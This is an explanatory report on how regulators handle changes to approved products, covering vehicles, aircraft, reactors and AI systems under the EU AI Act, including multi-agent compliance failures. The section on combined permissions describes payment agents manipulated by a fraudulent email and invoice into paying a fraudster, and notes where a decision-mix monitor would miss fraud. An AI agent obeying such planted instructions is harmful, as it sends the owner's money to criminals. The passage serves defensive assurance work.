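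Under the United Nations' vehicle rules, by contrast, approval covers the vehicle with its driving system installed. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task without a human driver. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July that the regulation will be adopted as UN Regulation No. 185 unless more than one-fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. It would then enter into force at once, except in countries that had objected or had said they would not yet apply it.

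Older rules on automated driving contained more fixed tests. Under Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a car must avoid hitting another vehicle that cuts in front of it if the time left before a collision is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is how much faster the car is going than the other vehicle, in metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared removes the difference in speed after the gap has shrunk by *v*²/12 metres, a distance that the car would cover in *v*/12 seconds at its original relative speed. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the brakes to engage. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the car must avoid the collision if it has more than about 1.2 seconds. An inspector can test this on a track and anyone can check the result.

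A regulator could write such a test because lane keeping on a motorway involves few manoeuvres. A driverless taxi has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and police officers who wave it through a red light. No list of tests could cover all of these, and a developer could tune its system to any list the regulator published. The drafters therefore rely more on the manufacturer's management, its safety case and its reports from road use than on strict pass marks, according to the account of the negotiations in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

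The safety case has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a driverless shuttle, one claim might be that it stops for every pedestrian on the crossings along its route. The argument would compare the distance at which its sensors detect people with its stopping distance, and the evidence would come from simulations, track tests and road trials. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a performance rule without a numerical threshold.

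The management system must cover the driving system's whole life, and auditors examine it. If a manufacturer uses simulations as evidence, it must show that they are credible. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports specified occurrences to the authorities. This monitoring and reporting can supply evidence about rare events that test-driving cannot.

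The authority also runs its own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let assessors choose scenarios from the safety case and the operational design domain, including some at or beyond the domain's boundary. If the system helped cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to explain what it had corrected before the system could be approved. The drafts are less strict about how many scenarios are enough. A European Commission proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing the number of fallback tests and instead encouraged manufacturers to explain their choice.

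This flexibility means that two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree, whereas the test for cutting in produces the same result everywhere. Under this treaty, an approval from one country is normally valid in the others, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient. The negotiators have listed the provisions on mutual recognition for further work. China told the negotiators that its national rules, based on a parallel UN text, contain additional and more detailed provisions.

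Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A fixed list of tests might have missed it as well, but the accident is a strong reason to give assessors enough time and expertise to look for what a safety case leaves out. (Separate UN rules govern later updates to a vehicle's software.)

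### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act leaves most assessments to the provider, with no outside body examining the system first. Under the self-assessment procedure, the provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which manufacturers use on many kinds of products to declare that the products meet EU law.

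The alternative is a *notified body*, an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products. It audits the quality management system, examines the documentation and can demand further tests. The table shows which procedure applies.

| High-risk system | Assessment | Date for the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, exam marking and most other listed uses | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
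| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | Provider or notified body if the provider fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a lift or medical device | Procedure in the law on that product | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of an aircraft | Aviation law | When aviation rules incorporate the requirements |

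Harmonised standards are technical standards that the Commission has requested and listed, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that the standards were not ready in time. If the standard for biometric systems is still missing in December 2027, providers of these systems will generally lose the option of self-assessment.

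The postponement also exempts some systems for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without a new assessment until the provider significantly changes the design. That gives providers a reason to release early and then leave a flawed design unchanged.

Whether an AI system in a product counts as high-risk depends on whether it is a *safety component*. Under the Act, this means a component that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The 2026 regulation kept both parts and added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The provider determines that purpose. The regulation's introductory recitals exclude systems meant solely for convenience, automation, efficiency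 or better performance.

The two parts of the definition may conflict. Suppose software decides which lift to send to which floor, and its provider describes its purpose as shorter waiting times. Under the new wording, it has no safety function. But if the lift's design lets an error in that software open the doors onto an empty shaft, its failure endangers people, so the second part of the definition seems to apply. A recital can guide a court but can't override the definition. Whether the software is dangerous depends on the lift's design, in particular on whether a separate interlock keeps the doors shut. Manufacturers therefore seem to have a sensible incentive to add the interlock, which makes the lift safer and gives them a good argument that the scheduling software is no longer a safety component.

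Even for a safety component, the AI Act applies this way only if the product itself falls under a law that requires an outside assessment. The European Union explains in a recital that this condition does not force every such product to go to a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it.

Notified bodies may also be scarce. Those already designated under product laws can assess AI systems, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. To continue after that, a body will need its own designation under the AI Act, which will specify the types of AI system it is competent to assess. The Act has no close equivalent to the distinction in aircraft certification between approving a model and approving its installation, because its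 high-risk procedure assesses a system for its intended purpose.

### When compliant parts form a non-compliant whole

The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and a bank may use many AI components to decide on loans. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) shows that every component can pass its own check while the bank's lending breaks a rule about outcomes. The three researchers work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory.

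Their example involves two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy on average. The second group has short credit histories, so estimates about its members are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − *λs*

Here *s* is the uncertainty and *λ* sets how cautious the component is. For example, two applicants both have an estimate of 0.55, *λ* is 0.3 and the pass mark is 0.40. For the first applicant, *s* is 0.30, so the score is 0.46 and the component approves the loan. For the second, *s* is 0.65, so the score is 0.355 and the component refuses it.

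The check on each component tests whether applicants with the same *score* receive the same decision. They always do, so every component passes. But the second group has lower scores throughout, and the bank approves fewer of its members. If the law limits the difference in approval rates, the bank can break that law even though every component passes.

In a simulation with 200 components, the difference grew from 5 percentage points to 41 while no component failed its check. When a central monitor tracked the overall difference and restricted the most cautious components, the difference stayed at 5.2 points. The simulation shows that the mechanism can occur but not how large it is in practice. It made the components more cautious at almost every step, so a growing difference was close to inevitable, and the monitor measured the true difference immediately and without error. De la Chica Rodríguez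 and colleagues describe the monitor as idealised and make no claim about real lending.

The example is also weak as an argument about *combining* parts, because a single component would produce the same kind of gap. It shows that the check measured the wrong thing. The paper lists other compliance failures that do require several components. Agents may influence one another's incentives, react to the same signal, pass information through shared memory, or produce a result for which nobody is responsible. They may also have permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

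The last of these is easy to reproduce with payments. Suppose one agent can add suppliers to the approved list but can't pay anyone, while the example agent can pay listed suppliers but can't change the list. An assessor examining each agent alone could reasonably approve both. But if a fraudster's email persuades the first agent to add an account and a false invoice persuades the second to pay it, the fraudster gets the money without either agent exceeding its permissions. Accountants have long prevented this by giving the two tasks to different people, but that works only if the same message is unlikely to deceive both. Two agents built on the same language model may well make the same mistake.

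Safe limits on individual components do not guarantee a safe limit for the whole system. If two departments each install a certified agent with a limit of €20,000 a day, and both agents draw on one account, the company can lose €40,000 a day even though each certificate is correct. The company needs a limit on the account, enforced by a control that checks every payment.

In principle, an assessor could search for such combinations in advance. The paper cites a proof that it is Π₃-complete to decide whether a collective decision procedure can ever produce an outcome for which no individual agent is responsible. Computer scientists believe Π₃-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones. This is a worst-case result, and an assessor can check by hand two agents with a short list of permissions. But a complete search may be impractical with dozens of agents that share tools and memory,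 so part of the assurance has to come from watching the whole system in use.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose to compare the mix of decisions that the system actually makes with the mix its owner expected:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D*/ln 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *M*₂ is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap. If the company expects 10% of payments to go to new accounts and 30% do, *M*₂ is about 0.95. In a second simulation, a monitor using *M*₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation became visible, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. The simulation's designers had made harmless behaviour shift first, which favoured *M*₂. *M*₂ would also miss a fraud that left the proportions unchanged, such as replacing genuine invoices with the same number of false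 ones.

EU regulators have begun to consider combinations of AI systems when deciding which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same would apply to linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. This would stop a provider from splitting a credit-scoring system into pieces that each look harmless. The guidelines might not cover the bank in the simulation if each component decided alone on different applicants, because no single decision would depend on their joint output. To expose that gap, the law would have to require the bank to measure approval rates across all its components.

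## Change rules in aviation, nuclear power and road vehicles

Repeating a full assessment after every change to a product would be slow and expensive, and firms might stop correcting faults to avoid it. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and road vehicles have dealt with this problem for decades by requiring approval for only some changes.

### Minor, major and significant changes to aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Under 14 CFR 21.93, in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change to that design is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Replacing a reading lamp with one of the same weight would normally be minor, and fitting a more powerful engine would be major.

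For a major change, the applicant must give the FAA supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and sign a statement that they do. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved under a method the FAA has accepted, before submitting any data.

"Appreciable" has no numerical definition, so firms and regulators argue about what it covers. When the FAA drafted guidance on the boundary in 2009, a trade association of parts makers complained that the draft added uncertainty and seemed to subject some changes to a more demanding procedure than they needed, according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010).

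A separate question is which edition of the safety rules applies. A manufacturer may want to change an aircraft that the FAA first approved 40 years ago, and the rules have become stricter since then. Under 14 CFR 21.101, the change and the areas it affects must normally meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The applicant may use older rules, though none older than those in the original certificate, in three situations:

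- The FAA finds that the change is not *significant*.
- The change does not affect the area in question.
- Meeting the current rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. Replacing piston engines with turbines is one example. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

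The FAA introduced this system in 2000, in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. Small changes had accumulated into large differences from the original aircraft. The FAA therefore considers each change together with all relevant earlier ones, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the current rules by dividing a large change into small ones.

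The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the applicant evaluates the change and its effect on the aircraft instead of certifying the whole aircraft again. This approach saves a great deal of work but depends on the applicant correctly identifying everything the change affects.

### The eight questions for a reactor operator

Under 10 CFR 50.59, US reactor operators first decide for themselves whether a change needs the regulator's prior approval. The approved baseline is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures, the accidents the designers considered and the calculations showing that the plant can withstand them. The operator must keep this report up to date.

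Some operating limits are part of the licence, and the operator always needs an amendment to change those. For other changes to the plant or procedures described in the report, the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out eight criteria, which amount to the following questions. Would the change:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed?
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an analysed malfunction of equipment important to safety?
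3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed accident?
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction of such equipment?
5. make possible a different type of accident from any analysed?
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any analysed?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material?
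8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies?

If every answer is no, the operator can proceed without asking the NRC. If any answer is yes, the NRC has to decide, and the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. A yes does not mean that the change is unsafe.

NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, gives numbers for "minimal". If an operator calculates that a change would make a malfunction more than twice as likely, it needs an amendment. The calculated radiation dose from an accident may increase by up to 10% of the gap between that dose and the regulatory limit. For example, if the limit is 250 millisieverts and the calculated dose is 50, the gap is 200 and the dose may increase by up to 20.

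The dose is then 70 and the gap is 180, so the next change can add 18. After ten such changes, the remaining gap is

200 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 70 millisieverts

and the calculated dose has risen from 50 to about 180, although each increase was minimal. In practice, the guidance also requires the dose to stay below lower NRC values for particular accidents, which would often stop this sooner. But the weakness is real, because 50.59 adds each completed change to the baseline for the next one. The FAA's practice of looking back at earlier changes is better protection against gradual drift.

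The fifth and sixth questions are the most useful for software, because an update may make every known fault less likely and still introduce one that nobody analysed. An average failure rate would not reveal the new fault.

The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change did not need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. It must keep its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

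### The NRC's proposed revisions

The regulation still contained all eight criteria in July 2026, when the NRC proposed changing how three of them work. That proposal was still pending in the autumn. FedScoop reported that in October the NRC described a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the current reform order.

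One proposed revision would let the operator answer the first two questions with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of many equipment failures to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. The model would have to cover the change fully and be one the NRC had already accepted in an earlier application. The operator would also have to maintain the plant's safety margins and its layers of independent protection. The other six questions would still apply.

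The other revision would relax the eighth question. An operator could adopt a new method of calculation without an amendment if the NRC had already approved the operator's programme for testing such methods and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC would then approve the process for judging methods instead of reviewing each one.

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) endorsed an industry method that some newer plants, those licensed under a particular risk-based approach, may use instead of the 50.59 criteria.

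The NRC is also revising its guidance on digital equipment. Operators took language in guidance from 2002 to mean that they could not replace a reactor's protection system with a digital one under 50.59. The NRC now says this reading was mistaken and wants to remove the language, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft keeps an assessment of common-cause failure in software.

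### The identifier that ties a car's software to its approval

A car manufacturer can send new software to a million vehicles overnight, so the cars on the road can quickly become different from the approved design. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, addresses this in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

The regulation requires each manufacturer to have a *software update management system*, a set of internal procedures. An approval authority or its technical service assesses the procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it and check that the update is compatible with their hardware and other software. The manufacturer must also assess and record whether the update affects any characteristic covered by an approval, adds or enables a function that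 was absent at approval, or affects any other system needed for safe driving.

The vehicle has to protect updates against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

An identifier called the *RXSWIN*, where X is the number of a UN regulation, links the car's software to the approval. A car with automated lane keeping under Regulation No. 157 would have an R157SWIN. This identifier represents all the software that matters to that approval, which may be spread over several computers. The manufacturer records which software versions belong to each identifier, along with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard port on the car and compare it with the approval.

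When an update changes this software in a way that needs an extended or new approval, the manufacturer assigns a new identifier. If the manufacturer decides that no approval is needed, the identifier can stay the same. A matching identifier shows that the car should have software the manufacturer considers approved, but not that the manufacturer judged every update correctly, so an authority also has to audit some of those judgements.

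### One software update in three industries

Suppose a safety function reads two sensors and acts only when both report danger. Its developers find that it sometimes acts too late, so they leave the hardware alone and change one line of code to make it act when either sensor reports danger.

Suppose also that each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in a given month, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real danger when one occurs. If the sensors fail independently, the results are approximately:

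| | Both sensors must agree | Either sensor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| False action in a month | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Missed danger when one occurs | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The update makes missed dangers about 2,000 times less likely and false actions about 2,000 times more likely. Whether it improves safety depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

On an aircraft, the function might push the nose down to prevent a stall. The update clearly affects reliability and operation, so it is a major change and needs approval under FAA procedures. It is less certain whether the aircraft must meet current rules. If the original certification assumed that one faulty sensor could never trigger the function, the change could count as significant because that assumption no longer holds. But under FAA guidance, the term generally applies only to changes that make the whole aircraft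 distinct from earlier models, for example in range or payload. The manufacturer could therefore argue that an older edition of the rules applies.

In a reactor, the function might stop the main water supply to a steam generator when the water level is too high. A false alarm would cut off water that the plant needs for cooling. The likelihood of that malfunction has far more than doubled, so the answer to the second question is yes and the operator needs a licence amendment. Under the NRC's proposal, the operator might be able to show that the extra false alarms barely affect the risk of core damage, because other pumps can supply water. It could then proceed without an amendment if the answers to the other questions were all no.

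A manufacturer might want to update how a car's automated lane-keeping function brakes hard for an obstacle. Regulation No. 157 covers emergency braking, so the manufacturer has to notify the approval authority. The authority may extend the approval on the basis of the documents or ask for new tests. The manufacturer then assigns a new R157SWIN and sends out the update. In the United States, the manufacturer could release the update without prior approval, but would have to recall the cars if it created a safety defect.

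The three regimes reach similar results by similar means:

| | US aircraft | US reactor | Car under UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Certified design | Updated safety analysis report | Approved vehicle type and software identifier |
| Threshold for approval | Appreciable effect on airworthiness | Yes to any of eight questions | Effect on an approved characteristic |
| Who judges the change first | Manufacturer, by an accepted method | Operator | Manufacturer, under an assessed system |
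| Record | Supporting data and compliance statement | Written evaluation and regular report to the NRC | Assessment and software versions for each update |
| The imaginary update | Major change, needs approval | Needs a licence amendment | Authority decides whether to extend the approval |

In all three sectors, the firm that wants to make a change classifies it first. The regulator sees the change in advance only if the firm recognises that it crosses the threshold. This is hard to avoid, since no authority could examine every change, but it makes the regime depend on the firm's own safety analysis.

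### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of a design change that the safety assessment did not fully reflect. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 by amending that certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which made the nose rise more readily at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could turn the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

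Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force requirement. A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger a movement about four times as large. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

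Boeing made this change before the FAA had certified the MAX, so the classification of changes to a certified design did not apply. The relevant baseline was Boeing's own safety assessment, which rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing reviewed the rating after the expansion and kept it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind the rating had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in the tests therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose than pilots would in a real failure.

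The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the expansion. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers said they did not. The staff who decided how much training pilots would need did not know about it either.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A sensor had given a false angle of attack, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to raise it. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157. Authorities around the world then grounded the aircraft.

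Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond, and that relying on one sensor had left MCAS vulnerable. They also identified a miscalibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. Better change control might well have prevented one bad reading from causing a crash, though it would not have corrected the sensor.

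A review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It recommended revising the rules on changed aircraft so that applicants evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft. This recommendation addresses the main weakness of 21.101, which limits the work to the change and the areas it affects. The larger stabiliser movement was dangerous in combination with a single sensor, repeated activation and a crew dealing with several alarms at once, although on its own it may look like a new value for one parameter.

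When the FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the flight-control software. The software must compare both angle-of-attack sensors, normally act only once for each high reading, and leave the pilots enough control to counter it.

### The 2020 US law

The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must also require a safety assessment for each significant design change that considers effects on the whole aircraft and uses realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. The Act also tightened the FAA's control over certification work that the agency delegates to manufacturers.

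Congress also ordered the FAA to begin revising its process for approving changed designs. By August 2026, almost six years later, this had not produced a new test in section 21.101 for deciding which changes are significant. According to the eCFR, a change was still automatically significant only if it altered the general configuration, the principles of construction or the certification assumptions. The section's latest amendment, in 2024, concerned fuel efficiency. The rule that investigators criticised remains largely the same, although the FAA can improve its practice through guidance and stricter disclosure should help.

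A further provision would have stopped the FAA from certifying large aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two other MAX models by then. Congress exempted applications made before the Act, on condition that the MAX fleet received other safety improvements. One reason was that pilots who move between similar aircraft may make mistakes if the alerts differ. Even so, the episode shows that it is hard to impose current rules on an old design once airlines have ordered hundreds of aircraft.

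### Delay and understatement

Approval procedures can delay changes that improve safety. Under the eighth question of 50.59, an operator may need a licence amendment simply because a more accurate calculation differs from the method in its safety report. According to Power Magazine, the NRC thinks some changes that needed approval during the construction of two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, may not have been important to safety. If someone formally contests an amendment, the hearing alone can take a long time. For cases announced from 3 December 2026, new procedures set a usual schedule of 12 months for licence amendments, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

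The size of this cost is uncertain. The NRC estimates that its July proposal would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion, but that figure covers 17 sets of reforms, from emergency planning to fuel, and does not separate out change control. The NRC is acting under a presidential order to speed up licensing, so its examples naturally emphasise delay. They do not show how many harmful changes the reviews prevented, which would be hard to count.

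Unclear thresholds also cause delay. If operators did avoid digital protection systems because they misread the 2002 guidance, examples of permitted changes would probably have helped them more than a lower standard. Another way to reduce delay is to let manufacturers get approval for planned changes in advance, as US medical-device law does.

The threshold also gives firms a reason to describe a large change as a small one. Congressional investigators examining the MAX found minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting in which participants warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function could increase the certification and training work. The participants discussed presenting it as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the 737's tail. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a commercial reason to keep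 the MAX similar to earlier 737s.

A higher threshold reduces this incentive for minor improvements but lets more risky changes through. Basing the threshold on facts that an outsider can check is more useful. Boeing could choose to describe MCAS as an extension of an existing system, but it had much less room to argue about whether the maximum movement had risen from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, or whether one sensor could now trigger MCAS.

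## Change rules for AI systems

AI systems change more often, and in more ways, than aircraft or reactors. A provider can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, add a tool or loosen a filter in an afternoon, and the model's supplier may replace it without asking the provider. The EU's AI Act applies a test borrowed from product-safety law to such changes. US medical-device law lets a manufacturer get a set of future changes approved together with the original device. Both approaches depend on someone being able to tell what a change affects, which is much harder for a learned component than for a sensor or a line of code.

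### The two triggers in the AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, even if it stays with its current user. Under Article 3(23) (Osborne Clarke's consolidated text), an unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, logging and human oversight, or changes the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

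Recital 128 gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If the example agent were a high-risk system, moving the permission check from a separate program into the model's prompt would be a change of this kind.

Read literally, "affects" could include an improvement. The Commission's handbook on EU product rules, known as the Blue Guide, suggests a narrower reading. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) summarises the handbook's approach as a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. The Blue Guide also says that the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't alter. The handbook isn't binding, but a provider could reasonably cite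 it.

Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The human resources department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

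| Change to the hiring system | Why the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | The software is the same, but it now affects more people and different jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings, but they help determine who gets an interview |
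| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The purpose is the same, but accuracy changes significantly |

The answer in each row depends partly on what the initial assessment covered. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment.

### Changes planned in advance

The Act excludes planned changes from substantial modifications in two places, with different wording. Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) excludes changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already determined at the time of that assessment and described in the technical documentation.

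If a vendor retrains its model offline every quarter, its system does not continue to learn in this sense, because the model in use stays the same between releases. The vendor could still rely on the general wording of Article 3(23), but it is less clear how detailed its plan would have to be. A plan that reads "We may retrain the model on new data" covers almost every update without specifying what the update may do. A stricter reading would require the plan to state the limits within which performance must stay, as Schnurr argues for systems that continue to learn.

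For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system. The same firm therefore writes the plan, decides whether it is specific enough and later decides whether an update falls within it. An authority can challenge these decisions, but usually only after the update is in use.

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. They were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026 and do not seem to have appeared by late November. The draft guidelines published in May cover only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on the resulting obligations to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The classification guidelines were still not final on 20 November, according to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which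 surveyed the Commission's latest work four days later, mentions a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but nothing on modifications.

Schnurr proposes that the guidelines list which changes count and which do not, as EU guidance on medical software already does. He also suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or who oversees the system. This would help engineers notice that a new system prompt or a looser output filter can matter as much as retraining. He warns against rigid criteria that would soon be out of date.

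### How a customer becomes the provider

A firm that changes an AI system it has bought can take on the provider's legal duties. Under Article 25, the firm takes on these duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Putting its own name on a high-risk system has the same effect, although a contract can then allocate the duties differently. The retailer in Schnurr's example would therefore become a provider when it started using the hiring system for promotions, and would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

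The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that particular system but has to help the new one. Since the amendments of July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

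A separate duty requires component suppliers to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, but has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. Schnurr therefore finds it unclear whether a supplier that prohibits such use must still help when a customer builds the supplier's system into a high-risk product. Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine.

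The Act doesn't seem to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A firm that sells access to a general-purpose system over the internet may have thousands of customers and know little about what they do with it. It may not learn that a customer has become a provider until that customer asks for documents.

Article 25 works best when somebody makes a deliberate decision. If a company builds a tool on a general-purpose system to rank job applicants, it has plainly given the system a new purpose. Schnurr contrasts this with a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which people in human resources gradually start using to summarise and compare CVs. An agent could begin such work on its own while pursuing a broader task. There may then be no moment when anybody changed the purpose, and no assessed baseline to compare the agent's later behaviour with.

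### An update in a hospital

Schnurr's most useful example is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses this estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate, with tighter limits for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

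The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. The new version is more accurate for elderly people, and the update falls within a change plan that the vendor declared in advance. On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification.

This could harm a patient. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital treats a risk above 20% as high, and that System C raises an alarm at a heart rate of 110 for high-risk patients and 130 for the rest. The old version of System A gave a certain patient a risk of 22%, and the new one gives 17%. After surgery, the patient's heart rate climbs to 120. System C would have alerted a nurse before the update, but now it raises no alarm, and System D may suggest moving the patient to a bed with less supervision.

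The estimate of 17% may well be the better one. But C's designers chose the limit of 130 by studying patients whom the old version of A had rated low-risk. That group now includes people it used to exclude, so C now handles patients nobody has tested it on.

The definition of substantial modification does not fit this situation well, because System A changed within its plan and System C did not change at all. Schnurr says it is not obvious where the modification lies, or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that connected their systems. Article 72 of the Act helps somewhat, because it requires a provider's monitoring after release to include, where relevant, an analysis of how its system interacts with other AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and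 it would be sensible for that guidance to address such cases. But monitoring can detect the problem only after C has begun to miss patients.

An interface contract would work earlier. System A's vendor could guarantee what the score means as well as its format, for example that 20% refers to the risk of complications within 30 days in a stated population. If the vendor changed the population, it would have to notify the vendors and hospitals that rely on the score, and they would have to test their own systems before switching to the new version. The hospital could also keep sending the old score to System C until C's vendor had finished testing. A law requiring this would need to cover systems that a hospital connects itself, since their vendors may have no contract with each other.

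### Predetermined change plans for medical devices

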